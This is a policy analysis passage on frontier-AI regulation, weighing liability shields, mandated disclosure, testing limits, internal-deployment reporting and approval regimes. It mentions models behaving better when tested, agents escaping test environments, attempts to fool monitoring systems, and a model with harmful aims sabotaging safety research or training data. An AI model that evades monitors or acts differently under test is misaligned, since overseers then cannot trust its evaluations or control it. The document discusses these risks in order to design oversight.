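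But liability also gives developers a financial reason to buy safeguards. Suppose a better filter would cost $10 million and cut the chance of an attack from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. It would prevent $16 million in expected harm, so Alder ought to buy it. If victims have a 70 per cent chance of winning, the filter would save Alder $11.2 million in expected damages, so Alder would buy it. Immunity would eliminate that saving, and Alder would not buy the filter.

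A compromise is to protect the report instead of the company. American law keeps the conclusions of federal air-crash investigators out of lawsuits for damages, and a 2005 statute does much the same for internal reports that hospitals send to patient-safety organisations. Plaintiffs may still prove the underlying facts in other ways. In the example, though, if the rule hid the test record so well that victims' chances fell back to 30 per cent, the filter would be worth only $4.8 million to Alder, and Alder wouldn't buy it. A privilege of this kind therefore makes sense mainly where the regulator can use the report to require the filter.

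The other benefit is certainty. A developer that has built a business on a model, and customers who have built theirs on top of it, lose a great deal if officials change their position on facts they already had. The permit shield exists partly to prevent this. Certainty is a good reason to make a regulator explain what has changed before it withdraws its agreement, but a much weaker reason to deny compensation to people in a shopping centre who had no part in that agreement.

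Liability shields may also reward paperwork rather than safety. A company will meet the statute's conditions as cheaply as it can, and under SB 3444 that can cost very little. Alder would have bought the better filter if its immunity had required it, so whether a shield improves safety depends on whether someone can write standards that companies meet by making their systems safer. For frontier models, that is still largely an unsolved problem.

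Such protections also change how regulators behave. If an official's silence protects the developer, a cautious official will always object to the report or ask for one more test, because the official will get the blame for a disaster and little credit for a product that worked. Developers would respond by sending everything they have, so that they can later claim to have disclosed it. The Supreme Court expected something like the officials' reaction in *Richmond*, where it warned that agencies would give less advice if every mistake bound them. In *Buckman*, it expected companies to submit too much.

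### When a shield is defensible

The cases suggest some conditions for protecting a developer. Its disclosure has to be complete, and the statute should define completeness by a list, as the water permit form does. Every run should count, and ignorance should not excuse an omission. The developer has to prove that it disclosed the danger, since it has the records. The regulator must also have made a decision. Silence shouldn't count as one, because it may mean only that nobody had time to read the file.

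The developer should have to keep its disclosure up to date for as long as the model is in use. The protection would cover the model as the developer described it. It would end if the developer learned something important and didn't report it, or changed the model beyond agreed limits. A fixed term would also help. Water permits last no more than five years, but one year would probably be long enough for an AI model.

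The scope of protection should match what the regulator could judge. A developer that promptly reports a failed test could fairly be spared a fine for the failure and later punishment for a release that officials knowingly allowed. The regulator must still be able to stop the model if it proves dangerous. Protection from victims' claims needs much stronger grounds and should come with another source of compensation for them. Congress did this for childhood vaccines in 1986, when it limited lawsuits against manufacturers and set up a fund, financed by a tax on each dose, that has since paid out more than $5 billion.

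Finally, a developer that conceals anything must lose all its protection, including for what it did report. Otherwise it could disclose nine bad results, hide the tenth and still be protected for the nine. The courts should be able to decide whether it hid anything, even if the regulator never noticed or would rather not say.

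## Whether oversight by disclosure suits catastrophic risks

Even if a developer conceals nothing, its report prevents no harm until someone reads it, understands it and acts in time. With most consumer products, this happens often enough to make disclosure useful. When the risk is catastrophic, this process can fail in more ways, and there are fewer chances to try again after a failure.

### From a report to a prevented harm

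Compare a kettle whose lid sometimes comes loose with a chatbot that can sometimes help someone make a pathogen.

| What has to happen | The kettle | The chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| The company learns of the danger | Customers complain after the first burns | A test has to ask the right questions, because people misusing the model won't complain |
| It reports the danger | A recall costs money, but the burns will come out anyway | A report may delay the launch, and silence may go unnoticed |
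| Someone reads the report | Officials, shops, journalists and lawyers | A few officials with clearances, because the details would help attackers |
| The reader understands it | A loose lid and a burn need little explanation | The reader must judge how much the answers add to what a biologist could find elsewhere |
| Someone can act | The maker recalls the kettles | The developer can withdraw a hosted model, but not published weights |
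| The action comes in time | Most of the kettles haven't hurt anyone yet | One successful attack may do most of the harm |

If each of the six steps works nine times out of ten, all six work only 53 per cent of the time. That may be good enough for the kettle, because new burns keep leading to new complaints. Three independent chances raise the probability of catching the defect to about 90 per cent, but officials may get only one chance with the chatbot.

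Kettle buyers can also act on a report themselves, by choosing another kettle. The economist Steven Shavell (2008) argues in *Liability for Accidents* that customers who fully understand a product's risks will pay less for a dangerous one, which gives its maker a reason to fix it. But most victims of a pathogen would never have bought anything from the developer, and a company that uses the chatbot to write software bears almost none of the risk, so it has little reason to switch. Officials therefore have to supply the pressure that would otherwise come from the market, and they can be slow even when they understand the problem, as the supervisors of Silicon Valley Bank were.

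### The critique of mandated disclosure

The best-known attack on disclosure laws is *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, by the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider (2010). They found several hundred such laws in California, Michigan and Illinois alone, and similar rules cover areas as varied as mortgages, surgery and dog breeding. They then surveyed studies of these rules and concluded that the rules generally don't work. They argue that even where disclosure seems to help, its drawbacks usually outweigh its benefits.

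They think failure is inherent in the method, because success requires an "impossibly long series of unlikely achievements". Lawmakers have to work out what people need to know and how much of it they can absorb. Companies have to interpret the rule, assemble the facts and present them without defeating the purpose. Readers then have to understand the facts and use them to make a better decision.

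Arguments that disclosure confuses readers mostly concern standard information given to people who face an unfamiliar choice, such as a patient deciding on prostate surgery. They mostly don't apply to an official who reviews frontier models for a living and can ask follow-up questions, compare several developers and call in a biologist.

The arguments about lawmakers and companies still apply to catastrophic risks. A legislature has to specify what developers must report about dangers it can't foresee. If it uses general words, the developers decide what those words mean, as they largely do when they write their frameworks under California's SB 53.

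Experts can also have too much to read. If ten developers each filed nine 200-page reports a year, a dozen officials could manage the resulting 18,000 pages. But suppose each developer also handed over the transcripts of every test run, 10,000 for each of five models. That makes 500,000 transcripts, which would take a dozen officials about nine years to read at 20 each a day. They would have to sample the transcripts or use software to pick out the worrying ones, and most would go unread. Regulators should still ask for every run, because doing so makes concealment harder.

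Ben-Shahar and Schneider also warn that disclosure rules can drive out better regulation, because a legislature can pass one with little opposition and then act as if it has dealt with the problem. In *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (2015), they say policymakers sometimes have to "bite the bullet" and decide which problems need a meaningful response. A risk of mass death is an obvious candidate for such a response.

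*Defending Disclosure*, in The Regulatory Review, argues that critics of mandatory disclosure overreach and ignore many situations in which it seems to work. California also gives some reason to doubt that disclosure always displaces stronger rules, since the state was considering minimum safety standards within a year of SB 53 taking effect.

### Rules beforehand or lawsuits afterwards

A government can make companies careful by letting victims sue, or by setting safety rules before anyone gets hurt. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, listed four things to consider when choosing between them: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run.

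The main argument for relying on lawsuits rather than rules made in advance is that a developer usually knows much more than officials do about its model and about what each safeguard would cost. If it expects to pay for any harm, it can use that knowledge to choose its own precautions, whereas a badly informed regulator may require the wrong ones. But governments know more than developers about some weapons, and often nobody knows what a new model can do. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that people often learn of a system's capabilities only after training or even deploying it. Disclosure also weakens the argument for lawsuits, because it gives the regulator some of the developer's knowledge.

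Developers' limited ability to pay supports the opposite conclusion. Shavell (1986) observed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that firms as well as individuals can cause more harm than their assets and insurance would cover. A developer worth $1 trillion could easily pay for a $1 billion disaster, the damage threshold for a catastrophic risk under SB 53. But a pandemic that killed a million people would cost $10 trillion if courts valued each life at $10 million.

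Suppose a $2 billion safeguard would cut the chance of that pandemic from 0.1 per cent to 0.05 per cent, preventing $5 billion in expected harm. The developer could lose no more than the $1 trillion it is worth, so the safeguard would reduce its expected losses by at most $0.5 billion, and the developer wouldn't buy it. In practice the reduction would probably be smaller, because a developer that had caused a pandemic would no longer be worth $1 trillion.

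The nuclear industry has the same problem. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) describes how the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps American nuclear operators' liability for radiological damage at the most insurance the industry can get. Victims would receive some money quickly, but the cap doesn't limit the damage from a meltdown. The United States also licenses its reactors rather than relying on the fear of lawsuits to keep them safe.

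Victims may also be unable to sue successfully. Someone who makes a pathogen might have used three chatbots, a textbook and a laboratory course, and investigators might never learn which of them mattered. Shavell notes that courts can in theory compensate by raising damages, just as a fine for concealment has to rise when the chance of detection falls. If victims of the pandemic had a one-in-four chance of winning, damages would have to be $40 trillion, four times the harm, which a developer would be even less able to pay.

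The cost of running each system seems less important here. Lawsuits cost nothing until somebody is hurt, while officials must examine safe models as well as dangerous ones. But Shavell cites estimates that lawsuits consume at least a dollar in legal and other costs for every dollar that victims receive. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, and the 144 resident examiners in ARI's story would cost about $43 million a year even at $300,000 each. That is small for this industry, and delaying useful products could cost far more.

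Two of the four considerations therefore favour setting rules in advance for catastrophes, one favours lawsuits, and the fourth gives little reason to prefer either. Shavell thought governments should directly constrain activities that pose major hazards to health or the environment. In a related theoretical study, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, he found that either method could turn out better, but using both is generally best. Lawsuits could still deal with ordinary harms from chatbots and give developers a reason to do more than the rules require.

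Disclosure alone doesn't meet the need for a rule in advance, because it may shame a developer into buying the $2 billion safeguard but doesn't require it. The rule doesn't have to require approval before release. A government could require particular safeguards or security measures and let the developer choose the release date.

### What honest testing cannot establish

Suppose a developer tests a model 10,000 times, sees no failures and truthfully reports this. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n, so statisticians treat 3/n as the upper limit on the failure rate, with 95 per cent confidence. For 10,000 trials without a failure, the limit is 0.03 per cent.

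If customers use the model ten million times a day, a rate of 0.03 per cent means 3,000 failures a day. The real number could be zero, but the tests can't show that. The developer would need 30 million trials without a failure to rule out more than one failure a day, and about 11 billion to rule out more than one a year.

An attacker can also keep trying until a rare failure occurs. At a failure rate of 0.03 per cent, someone who makes 10,000 attempts has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, and software can automate the attempts. Closing suspicious accounts after a few dozen attempts might therefore protect people better than another round of tests.

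All this assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Often they don't.

- The developer may have run 100 different prompts 100 times each. If the outcome depends mainly on the prompt, it has something closer to 100 trials than 10,000, and the limit rises from 0.03 per cent to 3 per cent.
- The tests may leave out a kind of use. Suppose one use in 1,000 is a long session in which the model controls other software, and the model fails in a tenth of those sessions. That makes 1,000 failures a day, and the developer could repeat its short tests for ever without seeing one.
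- The model may behave better in tests, as Volkswagen's cars did.

Testing cannot set a limit on the risk from dangers that nobody thought to test for, because no trials of them exist. Ziosi and colleagues report that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature, especially for frontier systems, whose abilities depend on how people prompt them and which tools and other software are connected to them.

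Approval has the same weakness, because a licensing authority learns no more from a report of 10,000 trials without a failure than any other reader does. It could still ask what would happen after a failure. Useful answers might include a staged release that begins with a few thousand customers, monitoring that can spot an attack in progress, or a limit on what an agent can do without a person's consent. These measures reduce the damage even from failures that the tests missed.

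### Harm before release

A developer's staff may use a model for months before any customer does, and some models never go on sale. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) covers models that do privileged work inside the company, such as writing training code, generating training data, testing other models or maintaining the company's systems. It includes models that are also on public sale, because a model can be far more dangerous when it has access to its developer's infrastructure.

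A review just before release may come too late to prevent some harms. The Hugging Face attack, for example, happened during a test. By the time of the review, a model with harmful aims, or one that someone had tampered with, could already have distorted safety research, put weaknesses into the company's code, or corrupted the data used to train its successor. A thief could also have stolen the model, or an insider could have misused it.

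Charnock and colleagues propose questions for developers in four areas.

- Capabilities: how the internal models relate to those on sale, how they score on tests of AI research skills, and what share of the company's internal computing for running models they use.
- Use: which tasks the models do, how long they run without human direction, and how much of their work on training systems an expert reviews.
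- Safeguards: how the company monitors the models, whether it has tried to fool its own monitors, and how the models score on tests for misaligned behaviour.
- Governance: which uses the company forbids, who has access, and how it responds to worrying behaviour.

Answering every question has costs, so the paper prioritises four: which worrying behaviours the developer watches for and how it would respond, how the abilities of its internal models differ from those of its public ones, what safeguards exist, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. The last would be particularly useful because officials could track the proportion over time. They would also need the total number of changes, since a developer that reviews 95 per cent of 20,000 changes a month still leaves 1,000 unreviewed.

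One proposal would have developers publish a summary and give the sensitive details to regulators or trusted evaluators. Developers would report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change, rather than waiting for the next release. Keeping sensitive details from the public also makes sense because if a company announced that it had moved much of its computing power to internal research, its rivals might speed up their own.

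The main weakness is that outsiders would struggle to verify the reports, as Charnock and colleagues acknowledge. They still think developers have little incentive to mislead, because the reports leave a written record that could later be used against them. That seems too optimistic, at least in California, where the penalties are so low. They also propose giving outsiders access, which is a better answer. A METR researcher spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. METR has since assessed the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a single study.

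Even accurate reports may arrive too late. The Hugging Face attack lasted less than a week, so a quarterly report would have described it only after it ended. This delay is the main argument for reviewing models before training or internal use. Kierans and colleagues want auditing and monitoring to begin at the earliest stages of development, because a model can acquire dangerous abilities during training, whatever its developer later decides to do with it.

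Belfield describes how such a system could grow out of simpler rules.

1. Developers tell the government before they start a frontier training run.
2. Later, they also have to submit a risk assessment, perhaps as a safety case that covers the expected abilities, security and testing plans.
3. Eventually regulators have to approve the run, as they already do for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments.
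4. At the end, regulators may also decide whether the developer can release the model.

Governments could discourage secret training by letting only compliant companies accumulate large numbers of advanced chips, and auditors could check how data centres use them. The scheme depends on frontier models continuing to need enormous computing power, which Belfield explicitly assumes. It would work less well if methods that need less computing power caught up, or if developers could spread training across many small sites.

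Before training, there is no model to test. Officials could check the company's security and require it to stop training at set limits, but they would be relying on forecasts of what the model will do. They would know much more if they reviewed the finished model before the company's staff start using it, as ARI proposes.

It is hard to decide when internal use begins, because engineers try out a model while they are still training it and keep changing it afterwards. A rule could instead require a review before a developer gives a model unsupervised access to the internet, to its own monitoring, or to the training of its successor. Engineers could then keep experimenting with the model in isolation. The review would still slow the company's research, including safety research. Anthropic set aside 24 hours for alignment tests before it let its staff use Mythos Preview widely, while ARI would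 give government testers 30 days.

### What disclosure does well

Defenders of disclosure can use the argument behind SB 53, that nobody yet knows enough to write good rules of any other kind. For example, officials can't set a sensible pass mark if they have never seen a developer's test results. Defenders can argue this without claiming that reports stop catastrophes.

Reports of near misses are especially valuable because catastrophes are too rare for regulators to estimate the risk by counting them. If agents escaped from test environments 100 times a year, and one escape in 1,000 led to mass harm, there would be one such disaster every ten years on average. Disclosure can show how often agents escape, but not what share of escapes would lead to mass harm. If that share were one in 100, the average would be one disaster a year. Even without knowing the share, a regulator that saw the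 number of escapes double would know that the danger was probably growing.

Mistakes in disclosure rules also do less harm than mistakes in approval rules. A pointless question wastes some staff time, and Charnock and colleagues expect most of the cost of reporting to come when companies first set it up. A badly designed approval rule can keep a useful medical or security tool from everyone who needs it.

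Reports can also strengthen other kinds of law. Kierans and colleagues point out that American courts judge negligence by what is reasonable, even if most of an industry does less. In 1932 a tugboat operator lost a case because its boat had no working radio receiver, although this was common at the time. If one developer reports that an inexpensive monitor catches most escapes, its competitors will find it harder to argue in court that they had no reason to install one.

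Most importantly, a developer's report can trigger a stronger regulatory power. A statute could say that if a developer finds that its model has a certain level of skill with pathogens, it may not use the model further until officials have accepted its safeguards. Officials could then act on what the developer knows before anyone is hurt. But developers would also have more reason not to report bad results, so the law would have to make the tests compulsory and let officials repeat some of them.

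The argument from learning is limited because somebody has to decide when officials have learned enough. With drugs, the learning took decades, and without a date for reviewing the rules on AI, a legislature can keep collecting reports while the models become more dangerous.

### Which form of oversight suits which risk

The best form of oversight depends on how quickly the harm arrives, whether anyone can reverse it, and whether it shows up in tests. In the table, "a power to stop" means officials can restrict or withdraw a model but don't have to approve each one. The ratings are judgements, since nobody has tried all three forms on frontier AI.

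| Risk | Disclosure alone | Disclosure with a power to stop | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse of a hosted model | Helps defenders prepare, but doesn't hold back the release | Good when attacks start small; poor when the first one could be catastrophic | Good for dangers that tests can find, at the price of delay |
| Misuse of open weights | Poor, because nobody can recall the model | Good only if officials act before publication | The best of the three |
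| Loss of control | Poor, because the report usually follows the event | Good if it covers internal use and the alarm comes quickly | Poor at release; better before internal use |
| Slow-building harm | Good for measuring it, but nobody has to act | Good only if officials can act without an emergency | Poor, because the harm appears after wide use |

Disclosure with a power to stop suits some kinds of misuse fairly well, such as breaking into company networks. Criminals who use a model for this will probably do it many times, and the developer and the police can study each break-in. A report also lets software companies fix weaknesses before attackers find them. A biological attack, however, might happen only once, and people can't fix their own vulnerabilities the way companies fix software. If a model might give substantial help with such an attack, waiting for evidence from real use would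 be reckless, so requiring approval before release is easier to justify despite the delay.

For loss of control, when review takes place matters more than its legal form. An official who can see the company's monitoring in real time might stop an incident within hours, even with weaker powers than a licensing authority. Requiring approval before internal use would also let officials check whether that monitoring works, which they can test directly by trying to get past it. It would be harder to test whether the model would try to escape control, particularly if it behaves well whenever it detects a test.

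Slow-building harms include a gradual loss of human skill as people hand decisions to AI, or a shift in public opinion because millions of people consult the same few chatbots. Suppose a chatbot changes the political views of one user in 200 each year. After ten years it would have changed the views of about 5 per cent of its users, but a test before release would almost certainly miss the effect, and no single month would look like an emergency. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would not help, because they require an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials would need years of comparable data from every large developer on how people use its models, and the authority to order modest changes long before anyone could call the harm a catastrophe.
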